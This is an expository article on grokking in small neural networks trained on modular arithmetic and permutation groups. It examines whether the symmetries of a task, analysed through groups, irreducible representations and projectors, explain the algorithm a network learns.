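# Do the symmetries of a task explain which algorithm a neural network learns?

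## Grokking, groups and the claim about symmetry

In grokking, a neural network fits all its training examples early but keeps giving wrong answers to examples outside the training set. Much later, with no change in the training procedure, it starts to get those right too. Researchers mostly study grokking on small mathematical tasks, because there they can list every possible question and take the trained network apart to see how it computes its answers. The algorithms they find are often closely related to the symmetries of the task. For example, adding hours on a clock face has rotational symmetry, and networks that learn this kind of addition tend to compute with rotations. Whether the symmetry explains the algorithm depends on what "explains" means, and we need one training run and a little group theory to make that precise.

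### One training run

The standard example comes from Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The answers to all 113 × 113 = 12,769 such questions form a square grid called the operation table. They trained the network on 30% of the table, about 3,800 entries, and tested it on the rest.

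Each number enters the network as a one-hot input, a list of 113 entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in that number's position. The embedding matrix turns this list into 128 adjustable numbers, called the embedding of the input. The network outputs 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer, and the highest score determines its answer. Weight decay shrinks all the network's adjustable numbers (its weights) a little at every training step, so a weight stays large only if learning from the training examples keeps increasing its size.

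One-hot inputs matter for the question about symmetry because they encode no relation between the numbers, such as 5 being next to 6. The task therefore amounts to filling in the blanks of a table of 113 arbitrary symbols. Any arithmetic structure in the trained network has to come from the pattern of the table, together with whatever the architecture and the training procedure favour.

Training accuracy in this run quickly reaches 100%, but test accuracy stays low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training examples). Blind guessing would score just under 1%. After about 10,000 epochs, test accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Nanda and colleagues saw the same pattern from five different random starting points. *Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) describes a repeat of the full 40,000 epochs that took 3.7 minutes on one graphics processor.

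*Grokking*, by Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), first described the effect and named it, before Nanda and colleagues studied it. In their most striking run, on division modulo 97 with half the table shown, training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the held-out half took close to a million steps to reach that level. They also found an early hint about symmetry, because operations that give the same answer when the two inputs are swapped, such as x + y, tended to need less training data than close relatives such as x − y. They suspected that part of this came from the architecture, since a transformer can learn such an operation simply by ignoring the order of its inputs.

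Later work has shown that the delay depends on the training setup. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough training data the gap between training and test disappears. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) likewise found that showing only 20% of the table was critical for the delay on addition modulo 97. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), rescaling the starting weights was enough to switch between grokking and ordinary learning on addition modulo 113, with data, architecture and regularisation (pressure towards simpler solutions) held fixed. The role of weight decay also varies. Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or some other form of regularisation. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, and in *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026), Hwang and Park's networks reached perfect test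 accuracy on modular addition without it, with 80% of the table shown.

These changes leave the full operation table and its symmetries the same, so the task's symmetries alone cannot explain whether there is a delay or how long it lasts. They might still explain what the network has learned by the end of training.

### Groups, subgroups and cosets

A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into a third. The operation must be associative, one element (the identity) must change nothing, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The whole numbers from 0 to 112 form a group under addition modulo 113, where the identity is 0 and the inverse of 5 is 108. This group is also commutative, meaning that a + b always equals b + a.

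*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) describes groups as "an abstraction of the idea of symmetry". For example, six rotations bring a regular hexagon back onto itself. Doing one rotation after another adds their angles, and a full turn counts as no turn, so the rotations combine exactly as the numbers 0 to 5 do under addition modulo 6. A group is only this pattern of combination, so the rotations and the numbers form the same group.

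Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, studies multiplication modulo 113, which has the same structure as addition modulo 112 once 0 is left out. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two powers of 3 adds their exponents, so replacing each number with its exponent turns the multiplication table into the addition table. Power and colleagues had already pointed out that a network with abstract symbols as inputs cannot distinguish two such tasks. Nguyen trained a network on multiplication using the same architecture and settings as Nanda and colleagues. It memorised the training examples by about epoch 500 and generalised between epochs 9,000 and 14,000, much as the addition network had.

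A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. In addition modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup because 3 + 3 gives 0. Adding a fixed number to every member of a subgroup produces a coset, and the cosets divide the group into equal pieces. Here the cosets are {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}. If part of a network treats 0 and 3 alike and otherwise respects addition, it must also treat 1 and 4 alike, and 2 and 5 alike, so it keeps only the information about which coset a number is in.

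### Addition modulo 6 by hand

A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. (Elsewhere in machine learning, "representation" means a network's internal encoding of its input.) A neural network computes mostly by multiplying by matrices, so it could plausibly encode a group this way. A representation that cannot be split into smaller ones that act independently is called an irreducible representation, or irrep, and every representation of a finite group is a combination of irreps.

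For addition modulo 6, each irrep has a frequency k and represents the number x as a rotation by k × x × 60 degrees.

| Frequency | Turn for x = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Dimensions occupied | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0°, 0°, 0°, 0°, 0°, 0° | 1 | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5} |
| 1 | 0°, 60°, 120°, 180°, 240°, 300° | 2 | {0} |
| 2 | 0°, 120°, 240°, 0°, 120°, 240° | 2 | {0, 3} |
| 3 | 0°, 180°, 0°, 180°, 0°, 180° | 1 | {0, 2, 4} |

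One can check any sum against the table. At frequency 1, the numbers 4 and 5 correspond to rotations of 240° and 300°. These add up to 540°, which is 180° after removing a full turn. That is the entry for 3, which equals 4 + 5 modulo 6.

The dimensions come from writing each turn as a cosine and a sine. Frequencies 1 and 2 each give two independent lists of six numbers. Frequencies 0 and 3 each give only one, because their sines are always 0. The cosine is always 1 at frequency 0 and alternates between 1 and −1 at frequency 3. The total is 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, the length of a one-hot input, so any list of six numbers, such as one row of an embedding matrix, splits in exactly one way into parts that belong to the four frequencies. Frequency 4 adds nothing new because it turns by 240° per unit, which is the same as frequency 2 run backwards.

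The kernel of an irrep is the set of elements that it sends to the identity matrix, here the numbers that produce no rotation. Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, give the rule for addition modulo n: a number g is in the kernel of frequency k when k × g is a multiple of n. When n is 6, frequency 2 cannot separate 0 from 3, so it carries only a number's remainder modulo 3. Frequency 3 carries only whether the number is odd or even. If the later layers received only frequency 3, they could at best determine whether the sum is odd or even, which would leave three possible answers.

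Frequencies 2 and 3 together distinguish all the elements of the group, because the only number in both kernels is 0. A set of irreps with this property is called faithful. Frequency 1 is faithful by itself. So even this small group has two different sets of rotations that could support correct addition, one using two dimensions and the other three, and the table above gives no reason to prefer either. There are many more options modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, each of the frequencies 1 to 56 is faithful by itself, and the network in the opening run learned to compute its sums with just five of them.

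The character of a representation gives the trace of each element's matrix, which is the sum of the diagonal entries. For a turn by an angle θ, the trace is 2 cos θ, which is largest when there is no turn. Chughtai and colleagues prove more generally that, for real matrices, a character reaches its maximum exactly on the kernel. If the irrep is faithful, the kernel contains only the identity, so the trace is enough to identify it.

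### Permutations of five objects

Addition is an easy test case, because it is commutative and its irreps are no more complicated than rotations of a plane. The usual harder case is S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means carrying out one rearrangement after the other. The order matters, because swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different result from making the same two swaps in reverse order.

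S5 has seven irreps, of dimension 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. An irrep of dimension d uses d × d matrices, and each of the d² positions in the matrix gives a list of 120 numbers, one per permutation. The irrep therefore occupies d² of the 120 input dimensions, and the squares add up to 120 (1 + 1 + 16 + 16 + 25 + 25 + 36). The rotations above do not follow this rule, because the four entries of a 2 × 2 rotation matrix repeat the same cosine and sine and so fill only two dimensions. Chughtai and colleagues warn that the sum-of-squares rule does not carry over to the cyclic groups (addition modulo n) when the matrices have to be real.

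One of the two one-dimensional irreps is trivial and sends every permutation to 1. The other, the sign irrep, sends a permutation to +1 if an even number of swaps produces it and to −1 if an odd number does. Its kernel is the subgroup of 60 even permutations, and the odd permutations form the other coset. The sign irrep has the same role here as frequency 3 had modulo 6.

The standard irrep has dimension 4 and comes from permutations shuffling five coordinates. Shuffling never changes the sum of the coordinates, and removing that one fixed direction leaves four dimensions. The character of a permutation is the number of objects it leaves in place, minus one: 4 for the identity, 2 for a single swap, and −1 for a permutation that moves everything. Only the identity has character 4, so the standard irrep is faithful. According to Jeong and colleagues, all the other irreps are faithful too, except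 the trivial and sign irreps.

Networks also grok S5, but more slowly. Jeong and colleagues trained twenty networks with one hidden layer on 40% of its multiplication table. All had fitted the training examples by step 400, but the median run did not reach 95% test accuracy until step 64,050. The fastest reached it at step 27,600 and the slowest at step 160,500. In 2022, Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on S5 and noticed that the permutations fell into clusters, each a coset of a subgroup, which is a structure that a plain lookup table would not be expected to have.

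### Three claims in one sentence

Observations like these can suggest that symmetry explains what the network does. Hwang and Park, who argue that symmetry drives generalisation, make three claims in their abstract: that the task's symmetries shape the geometry of what the network learns, that generalisation emerges while the network is acquiring those symmetries, and that the symmetries drive the process. These claims may all be true, but they are different, and evidence for one may not support the others.

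The claim that symmetry limits which solutions are possible is first a claim about the task, so someone can try to prove it before any network exists. But a proof only shows which solutions are permitted given certain requirements. As Jeong and colleagues write, "Nothing obliges gradient descent", the procedure that adjusts the weights, to end up among the solutions that the symmetry permits. Researchers therefore also need to inspect trained networks, and a network that filled in the whole table by some mechanism outside the permitted family would count against the claim. Training curves cannot replace that inspection. In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), transformers that had to chain two facts together produced a curve that looked just like grokking, although their answers did not pass through the correct intermediate fact.

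The claim that a network generalises *when* it acquires the symmetry is about timing, so testing it requires measuring symmetry throughout training in many runs, including runs that never generalise. The informative measurements are those taken before test accuracy starts to rise. A network that answers the whole table correctly automatically obeys every symmetry of the table, so finding symmetry and generalisation together at the end of training is uninformative. A network can also obey a symmetry without having learned the task. For example, a network that answers 0 to every question is perfectly commutative.

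The most ambitious of the three claims is that acquiring the symmetry *causes* the network to generalise. Even a tight correlation does not establish this. Jeong and colleagues point out that the delay could be a slow escape from the memorised solution, with the growing symmetry only a by-product of that escape. Separating the two explanations requires an intervention during training that makes the network more symmetric and leaves the rest unchanged. It also requires a control, an equally large change in an unrelated direction, because any large enough disturbance might move a network away from memorisation. A positive result would show that added symmetry can bring generalisation forward, but it would take further evidence to show that undisturbed networks generalise late because they acquire the symmetry late.

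## Writing down the symmetries of a task

To judge whether a task's symmetries explain the algorithm a network learns, we need to list them from the operation table alone. If we make the list after looking at the trained network, we can count almost any regularity in the weights as a symmetry of the task. The list also depends on what "symmetry" means, because researchers use the word for three things: changes to the inputs that leave the answer the same, changes to the inputs that alter the answer in a predictable way, and algebraic rules such as associativity.

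### Relabelling the inputs

Let f(a, b) be the answer to a task with inputs a and b. A symmetry of the task pairs a rule for changing the inputs with a rule for changing the answer. For every a and b, changing the inputs and then looking up the answer must give the same result as looking up the original answer and then changing it. The symmetry is an invariance if the second rule leaves the answer unchanged, and an equivariance otherwise.

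Modular addition has both invariances and equivariances. The sum is invariant to swapping the two numbers and to replacing (a, b) with (a + k, b − k). For example, 100 + 50 and 101 + 49 both give 37 modulo 113. Adding g to the first number and h to the second adds g + h to the sum, which is an equivariance.

That equivariance exists in every group. Jeong and colleagues write it as replacing (a, b) with (ga, bh), which turns the answer ab into g(ab)h. We call this the two-sided symmetry, because g acts from the left and h from the right. In S5 there are 120 choices for each of g and h, so there are 14,400 relabellings. S5 also has 120 invariances of the form (ax, x⁻¹b), where x and x⁻¹ cancel in the product. For addition, these are the maps (a + k, b − k) again. Swapping a and b is not an invariance of S5, because the order of two permutations matters.

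A workable procedure for any two-input task is:

1. Write out the full operation table, including the entries that the network will not see in training.
2. Decide which changes to the input pair to allow.
3. For each allowed change, compare old and new answers over the entire table. If they always agree, record an invariance. If each old answer always turns into one particular new answer, record an equivariance, together with the rule for the answers.
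4. Separately, record any algebraic rules that connect several entries.

It is easy to stop too early at step 3 and miss some symmetries. Addition modulo 113 has equivariances beyond the two-sided ones, because multiplying both numbers by the same nonzero m multiplies their sum by m. Jeong and colleagues also train networks on conjugation, where the answer is aba⁻¹, and use the fact that conjugating both inputs by the same element conjugates the answer. But that task also has invariances, since replacing (a, b) with (ag, g⁻¹bg) leaves aba⁻¹ unchanged.

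Software can find the symmetries of an unfamiliar table. A Latin square is a grid in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and each column, as in the table of any group. *Cycle structure of autotopisms of quasigroups and Latin squares* (2015) defines an autotopism as three permutations, of the rows, the columns and the symbols, that together leave the square unchanged. Autotopisms include every symmetry that relabels the two inputs separately. *Computing the autotopy group of a Latin square by cycle structure* (2013) gives a method for finding all the autotopisms of a square, but for highly structured squares it recommends nauty, a program that finds the symmetries of graphs.

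### How many invariances does addition have?

*Breaking Data Symmetry is Needed For Generalization in Feature Learning Kernels* (Tomàs, Mallinar and Belkin, 2026) states that addition modulo a prime p has exactly 2p invariances, or 226 for p = 113. Half of them send (a, b) to (a + k, b − k), and the other half also swap the two numbers, giving (b − k, a + k). Together they form a dihedral group, the group of rotations and reflections of a regular polygon with p corners.

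The paper is inconsistent about which maps it allows. Its definition allows automorphisms, described as relabellings that respect the group operation. Any such relabelling of the input pairs keeps (0, 0) in place, which would rule out the paper's own basic rotation, from (a, b) to (a + 1, b − 1). The proof instead starts from all permutations of the input pairs. One step then relies on two pairs being identical if they have the same answer, but (1, 4) and (2, 3) both give 5. The conclusion that there are only 2p symmetries is also false for arbitrary permutations, since the map from (a, b) to (2a + b, −a) preserves every sum and is not among the 2p.

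The count for an odd prime p depends on the class of maps as follows.

| Allowed changes to the input pair | Number that preserve every sum | For p = 3 | For p = 113 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same renaming for both numbers, with or without a swap | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A separate renaming for each number, with or without a swap | 2p | 6 | 226 |
| Automorphisms of the group of pairs | p(p − 1) | 6 | 12,656 |
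| Affine maps (an automorphism followed by adding constants) | p²(p − 1) | 18 | 1,430,128 |
| Any permutation of the input pairs | (p!)^p | 216 | a number with over 20,000 digits |

So 2p is the right count if the two numbers can be renamed differently. Suppose α renames the first number and β the second, and α(a) + β(b) always equals a + b. Setting b to 0 shows that α(a) = a − β(0), so α adds a constant k and β must subtract it. There are p choices of k, and swapping the two numbers doubles the count to 2p.

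This class also suits networks with one-hot inputs. Renaming a number only moves the 1 to another position in its list, and random initialisation of the embedding matrix treats every position alike. Rearranging the input positions cannot produce (2a + b, −a), because its first number depends on both a and b. The case for the top row of the table is stronger if a network uses one embedding matrix for both inputs, as Nanda and colleagues' transformer does, because any renaming must then be the same for both.

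The bottom row is useless as an explanation. Exactly 113 input pairs give each sum, and any shuffle of those pairs preserves the answer. But placing 113 copies of each answer on the grid at random produces exactly as many invariances, and the random grid has no pattern that a network could use to fill in missing entries. If we allow only separate renamings and the swap, the random grid almost certainly has no invariance except the map that changes nothing, whereas addition still has 226.

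A broader definition of symmetry can also let the answers change. *The geometry of diagonal groups* (2020) treats rows, columns and symbols alike, so that they may even trade places, and shows that the table of any group with n elements then has at least 6n² automorphisms. For n = 113, that is at least 76,614. The figure of 226 is smaller because it counts only invariances. A claim about "the symmetry group of modular addition" is incomplete unless it specifies which inputs may change, how they may change, and whether the answer may change with them.

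### Algebraic identities

Hwang and Park use "symmetry" more broadly. For modular addition, they list commutativity and associativity. In their second task, a network receives two points of a graph and predicts the length of the shortest route between them. The symmetry there is a triangle equality. If v lies on a shortest route from u to w, the distances from u to v and from v to w add up to the distance from u to w. Their third task is to compare people by attributes such as age or height. The symmetry there is transitivity, so if Ann is younger than Bea and Bea is younger than Cal, then Ann is younger than Cal.

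Only commutativity is an invariance in the earlier sense, because it means that swapping the inputs leaves the answer unchanged. Associativity can't be expressed as a rule for changing a single input pair, because it involves four lookups: a + b, b + c, and two more that use those answers as inputs. The triangle equality adds answers together and holds only for some triples of points, and transitivity is an if-then rule.

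A task can satisfy such a rule and have hardly any symmetry in the stricter sense. Hwang and Park train on a cycle and a path of 64 points each, and both obey the triangle equality. The cycle has 128 renamings of its points that preserve every distance, 64 rotations and 64 reflections. The path has only two, which are leaving every point in place and reversing the order. Arguments from group theory can therefore use many symmetries on the cycle but almost none on the path, even though Hwang and Park's account treats the two tasks alike.

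For addition, associativity is closely linked to the invariances. If a test uses the correct inner sums x + y and y + z, instead of looking them up in the table being tested, associativity only requires the table to give the same answer for (x + y, z) and (x, y + z). This is the invariance under (a, b) → (a + k, b − k) with k = −y. So whether a test of associativity checks an identity or an invariance depends on where it gets the inner sums.

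### Groups in disguise

Whether an identity holds also depends on how the inputs are named. Subtraction is neither commutative nor associative, but if we rename the second number from y to −y, its table becomes the addition table. Tomàs and colleagues give subtraction's invariances as replacing (a, b) with (a + k, b + k) or (−b − k, −a − k), so there are 2p of them, as there are for addition. Subtraction therefore has as much symmetry as addition, but checking only for commutativity and associativity would miss it.

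Multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 113, as in Nguyen's experiment, is equivalent to adding their exponents (discrete logarithms) modulo 112. The change of modulus affects the predicted solution. Hwang and Park's formula for a multiplication network's embedding places each number on a circle according to its exponent divided by the modulus p, but the divisor must be p − 1 for the angles to add up correctly around the circle.

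Another of their tasks, x + xy + y, is less obviously a group operation. Adding 1 to the answer gives (x + 1)(y + 1), so if we shift every number by 1, the task becomes multiplication. We have to set aside 112, because it shifts to 0 modulo 113 and always gives the answer 112. On the other numbers, we get an invariance by multiplying x + 1 by some nonzero k and dividing y + 1 by the same k. For example, with k = 2 the pair (1, 1) becomes (3, 0), and the answer is 3 both times.

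When no renaming is obvious, a Latin square can still be checked with a test that does not depend on the names. Gowers and Long (2019), in *Partial associativity and rough approximate groups*, call it the quadrangle condition and credit it to Brandt. Two rows and two columns of a Latin square meet in four cells, which form a rectangle. The square meets the condition if any two rectangles with the same symbols at three corresponding corners also have the same symbol at the fourth. In an addition table, if one corner is a and its neighbours are b and c, the opposite corner must be b − a + c, wherever the rectangle lies. Gowers and Long also prove the converse, that any Latin square meeting the condition is the table of a group once its rows, columns and symbols are suitably renamed.

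Some useful tables are not Latin squares. In the table for (x + y)² modulo 113, each nonzero answer appears twice in every row, so no relabeling can make it a group table. The table still has all 226 invariances of addition, as well as others, such as changing the sign of both numbers.

Hwang and Park handle these disguises by giving each operation substitute identities in place of commutativity and associativity. Their substitutes for commutativity are all correct. The next table shows whether their substitutes for associativity hold at x = 1, y = 2, z = 3, modulo 113.

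| Operation | Left side | Right side |
|---|---|---|
| x + y | (1 + 2) + 3 = 6 | 1 + (2 + 3) = 6 |
| x − y | (1 − 2) − 3 = 109 | 1 − (2 − (−3)) = 109 |
| (x + y)² | ((1 + 2) + 3)² = 36 | (1 + (2 + 3))² = 36 |
| x × y | (1 × 2) × 3 = 6 | 1 × (2 × 3) = 6 |
| x + xy + y | (2 × 3) × 4 − 1 = 23 | 2 × (3 + 4) − 1 = 13 |

The last entry fails because it has a sum where it needs a product. With the product, 2 × (3 × 4) − 1 gives the expected 23. As printed, the identity holds for only 25,313 of the 1,442,897 possible triples, or 1.8%. It looks like a misprint, but a training objective that used it would penalise correct answers. The operation x + xy + y is already associative, so it doesn't need a substitute.

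The entry for the squared sum has a different problem. Its inner terms, x + y and y + z, are not outputs of the task. The task gives only their squares, and the sign of a sum can't be recovered from its square. The entry therefore relies on sums that the task doesn't provide, so this "associativity" is really invariance under replacing (a, b) with (a + k, b − k).

### How much of the table each rule settles

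The practical value of a symmetry depends on how many held-out answers we can derive from the training examples by assuming it. In the split from the opening run, p = 113 and a random 30% of the table is used for training, which leaves about 8,938 pairs held out.

Commutativity determines the answer for a held-out pair if its mirror image is in the training set. The chance of this is 30%, except for the 113 pairs (a, a), which are their own mirror images. Commutativity is therefore expected to determine the answers for about 2,660 pairs, or just under 30% of those held out. This relies on the random split, because if the training set always included a pair together with its mirror image, commutativity would determine none of the held-out answers. A network that had learned commutativity perfectly but had otherwise only memorised its examples would still have no basis for answering about 70%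 of the test questions.

The invariance (a + k, b − k) is far more powerful. It links all 113 pairs that have the same sum, so one training example per sum is enough. The training set contains about 34 examples of each sum, and the chance that a particular sum has none is below one in 10¹⁷, so the invariance determines the answer for every held-out pair. Applying the single map (a + 1, b − 1) repeatedly gives the same result, but one step in either direction would determine the answer for only 51% of the held-out pairs.

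Associativity lets us infer held-out sums by chaining lookups in the training set. If the training set contains a + b = u and b + c = v, then u + c and a + v must be equal, so an example of either one gives the other. Each held-out pair has about 222 possible chains. Each chain needs three training examples, and the probability that all three are present is 0.3³, or 2.7%. On average, about six chains per held-out pair are complete, and more than 99% of the held-out pairs can be inferred in one round.

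Two-sided symmetry needs the least data. If we know one sum and know that adding g and h to the inputs adds g + h to the answer, we can work out every other sum. Likewise, in S5, one product determines all 14,400. But the rule for changing the answer already contains the group operation, so assuming this symmetry is close to assuming the solution.

| Rule assumed | Held-out pairs settled at 30% | Well-chosen examples that suffice for the whole table |
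|---|---|---|
| Commutativity | just under 30% | 6,441 |
| Associativity | over 99% in one round | 113 (one column) |
| All the maps (a + k, b − k) | 100% | 113 |
| Two-sided symmetry | 100% | 1 |

The single column works for associativity because adding 2 is the same as adding 1 twice, and so on. All these figures describe what follows logically from a rule and the examples. Gradient descent does not make these deductions, so the figures don't predict test accuracy.

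Without any examples, none of these rules singles out addition. For every k, the operation x + y + k is commutative, and it is associative because both ways of grouping three numbers give x + y + z + 2k. It also has every invariance (a + k, b − k) and the full two-sided symmetry. Only these 113 tables have that two-sided symmetry, because it forces f(a, b) to equal f(0, 0) + a + b. Gowers and Long make the same point for groups in general. Given any element x, the operation ax⁻¹b also defines a group, with x as its identity, and one cannot tell from the unlabelled grid which element was the original identity.

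Commutativity and associativity allow even more operations, including multiplication. A network that computed x + y + 5 would satisfy both identities perfectly but get all 12,769 sums wrong.

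## Deriving which solutions the symmetry permits

The symmetries of an operation table restrict its answers. Explaining the learned algorithm requires showing that these symmetries also restrict how a network encodes its inputs. Several researchers have derived such restrictions before training any network. Every derivation also relies on assumptions beyond the symmetry, and some of these restrict the encoding more than the symmetry does.

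### Building projectors from the group

Jeong and colleagues start from the embedding matrix E. Each row holds one number for each of the |G| elements of the group G, so it is a point in a |G|-dimensional input space. The projector onto a subspace of this space is a matrix P that keeps the part of a row lying in the subspace and removes the rest. Replacing E with EP removes any information about the inputs that the subspace does not carry.

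A classical formula gives the projector for each irrep i:

P_i = (d_i / |G|) × Σ_g conj(χ_i(g)) L_g

The sum runs over all elements g of the group. The other symbols mean the following:

- d_i is the dimension of the irrep.
- χ_i(g) is the irrep's character at g, which is the trace of the matrix for g.
- conj is the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary part. It changes nothing in S5, where all characters are real.
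- L_g is the |G| × |G| permutation matrix that moves the entry for x to the position of gx, for every x.

All of this follows from the multiplication table, so anyone can compute P_i before training.

For addition modulo 6, frequency 3 has character 1 at even numbers and −1 at odd ones. Its projector turns the one-hot list for 0 into (1, −1, 1, −1, 1, −1)/6. Frequency 2 takes an extra step because a rotation of the plane splits over the complex numbers into two one-dimensional irreps, one for each direction of turning. In this case they are frequencies 2 and 4, and their projectors add up to a real matrix. That matrix turns the one-hot lists for 0 and 3, the two members of the kernel, into the same list, (2, −1, −1, 2, −1, −1)/6.

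For the standard irrep of S5, whose character at the identity is 4, every diagonal entry of the projector is 4 × 4/120. The 120 diagonal entries add up to 16, the dimension of the subspace.

### The projector theorem

The two-sided symmetry replaces (a, b) with (ga, bh). Let R_h be the matrix that moves the entry for x to the position of xh. A projector respects the two-sided symmetry if it commutes with every L_g and every R_h, so that renaming the elements and then projecting gives the same result as projecting and then renaming. Jeong and colleagues prove that these projectors are exactly the sums of P_i over some set S of irreps. They acknowledge that the algebra is classical.

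One direction has a short proof. L_g and R_h commute because (gx)h = g(xh), so P_i, a combination of the L_g, commutes with every R_h. It also commutes with every L_h, because each character takes the same value at g and hgh⁻¹. It is standard that P_i² = P_i and that P_iP_j = 0 for different irreps, so a sum of different P_i is also a projector.

For the other direction, suppose that P is any projector that respects both sides.

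1. Apply P to the one-hot list of the identity. Call the result t, with entry t(g) for element g.
2. R_x turns the identity's one-hot list into that of x. Since P commutes with R_x, applying P to the one-hot list of x puts t(g) at position gx. This holds for every x, so P = Σ_g t(g) L_g.
3. P also commutes with every L_h. Multiplying P by L_h on the left and by its inverse on the right turns each L_g into the matrix for hgh⁻¹, and P has to stay the same. So t(hgh⁻¹) = t(g) for all g and h.
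4. Every list with this property is a combination of the characters of the irreps, which is another standard result. So P = Σ_i c_i P_i for some numbers c_i.
5. Projecting twice is the same as projecting once, so P² = P. Because P_iP_j = 0 for different irreps, this means c_i² = c_i. Each c_i is therefore 0 or 1, and P is the sum of the P_i whose coefficient is 1.

If the embeddings are real numbers, complex irreps have to come in conjugate pairs, as frequencies 2 and 4 did above.

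The theorem narrows the possible subspaces from infinitely many to a finite number. S5 has seven irreps, so it has 2⁷ = 128 permitted subspaces, including the zero subspace and the full space. Addition modulo 6 has four frequencies, so it has 2⁴ = 16.

Both sides of the symmetry are necessary for this. With only the R_h condition, the proof stops after step 2 and leaves infinitely many subspaces. We can construct one of them in S5 by reading gx as "first x, then g" and labeling five places with the numbers −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. For each of five objects, we list the number of the place to which each permutation moves it. This gives five lists of 120 numbers, of which four are independent because the five lists add up to 0. They span a four-dimensional part of the standard irrep's 16-dimensional subspace. Replacing x with xh renames the objects, which only reorders the lists and leaves their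 span unchanged. Replacing x with gx attaches the numbers to different places, which usually gives a different subspace. Starting from other numbers, such as 0, 1, 3, 7 and 20, would give yet another. In general, one-sided symmetry permits parts of an irrep's subspace whose dimension is any multiple of d_i, so 4, 8 or 12 dimensions here.

The result also depends on requiring no more than two-sided symmetry. Jeong and colleagues reason that renaming the elements doesn't change the task, so a subspace determined by the task must be unchanged by the renaming. But for addition modulo 113, multiplying every number by the same nonzero m is also a renaming, and a suitable m turns any nonzero frequency into any other. A subspace that was unchanged by these renamings too would have to contain all 56 nonzero frequencies or none. Only four subspaces would be left, and the five-frequency network that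 Nanda and colleagues trained would fall outside the permitted family. This problem doesn't arise for S5, because the only renamings that preserve its multiplication replace x with gxg⁻¹, and the two-sided symmetry already covers those.

Training need not respect even the two-sided symmetry, since a random training set contains some input pairs without their renamed versions.

### Faithfulness and the accuracy ceiling

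Symmetry permits some useless subspaces, including the empty one. Jeong and colleagues therefore add two requirements based on what the task needs, not on its symmetry. One is faithfulness, which means that the irreps in S together distinguish all the elements. If they don't, we can calculate how much accuracy the network loses.

Let K be the kernel of an unfaithful set S, and suppose that the inputs reach the network only through embeddings restricted to S.

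1. If k is in K, every irrep in S gives a and ka the same matrix, so a and ka have the same embedding. The elements merge into cosets of K, each with |K| members.
2. Take one coset for the first input and one for the second. They contain |K|² input pairs, which look identical to every later layer, so the network gives all of them the same answer.
3. The correct answers for these pairs fill one coset, so there are |K| of them. For a fixed first input, running through the second inputs produces each of these answers once. There are |K| first inputs, so each answer is correct for |K| pairs.
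4. The best single answer is therefore right for |K| of the |K|² pairs. The same is true for every choice of two cosets, so accuracy over the whole table is at most 1/|K|.

With frequency 2 modulo 6, for example, the network cannot distinguish the pairs (1, 1), (1, 4), (4, 1) and (4, 4). Their sums modulo 6 are 2, 5, 5 and 2, so any one answer is right for at most two of them.

| Irreps that reach the network | Kernel | Most entries it can get right | Ceiling |
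|---|---|---|---|
| Modulo 6, frequency 2 | {0, 3} | 18 of 36 | 1/2 |
| Modulo 6, frequency 3 | {0, 2, 4} | 12 of 36 | 1/3 |
| Modulo 6, frequencies 2 and 3 | {0} | 36 of 36 | 1 |
| S5, sign | the 60 even permutations | 240 of 14,400 | 1/60 |
| S5, standard | the identity | 14,400 of 14,400 | 1 |

The ceiling holds for any depth, width or training time, because later layers can't recover information that the embedding has removed. It can differ slightly on held-out pairs alone, because a random split contains some answers more often than others. In the S5 split that Jeong and colleagues use, the held-out ceiling is 180 of 8,640 pairs, or 2.1% instead of 1.7%.

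The formula 1/|K| also holds for other tasks in which one input appears only once, such as conjugation, aba⁻¹. Otherwise, one has to count how often the most common answer occurs for each pair of cosets, and the ceiling can be higher. In the task 2x + 2y modulo 6, for example, replacing x with x + 3 leaves 2x unchanged, so frequency 2 is enough to answer every question and the ceiling is 1.

The ceiling rules out unfaithful sets of irreps, but it does not show that a successful network has to use irreps. A network could instead embed each number x modulo 113 as the plain number x. This encoding is outside the permitted family, so the ceiling does not apply to it, and its single dimension distinguishes all the inputs.

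### Completeness and the smallest candidates

The other requirement, completeness, is that the embedding must contain the whole d_i²-dimensional subspace of each irrep it uses. An embedding that respects both sides of the symmetry already meets this requirement, because every subspace in the theorem's family is complete. The argument for completeness is separate and addresses why a network that is not required to respect the symmetry would still end up with complete irreps.

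An irrep represents ab as the matrix for a times the matrix for b. Each entry of that product is a sum over a middle index, which runs over the columns of the first matrix and the rows of the second. Jeong and colleagues assume that the network scores a possible answer c by the character of c⁻¹ab, the scoring rule that maximises the margin between the correct answer and the best wrong one. The character is largest when c = ab, where it equals d_i. If the embeddings keep only k of the d_i middle indices, the correct answer's score drops to k.

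The correct answer can still score highest when an incomplete irrep lowers its score. Suppose the embedding for b keeps only the four-dimensional subspace from the numbered places, and the embedding for a keeps its mirror image. This amounts to keeping one middle index out of four. The correct answer then scores 1 and the best wrong answer 0.9, compared with 4 and 2 for the complete irrep. The correct answer still has the highest score for all 14,400 input pairs. So completeness, unlike faithfulness, is not strictly necessary for perfect accuracy, but the margin is much narrower without it. Jeong and colleagues found that networks restricted to incomplete irreps stalled short of full accuracy, so completeness seems to matter in practice.

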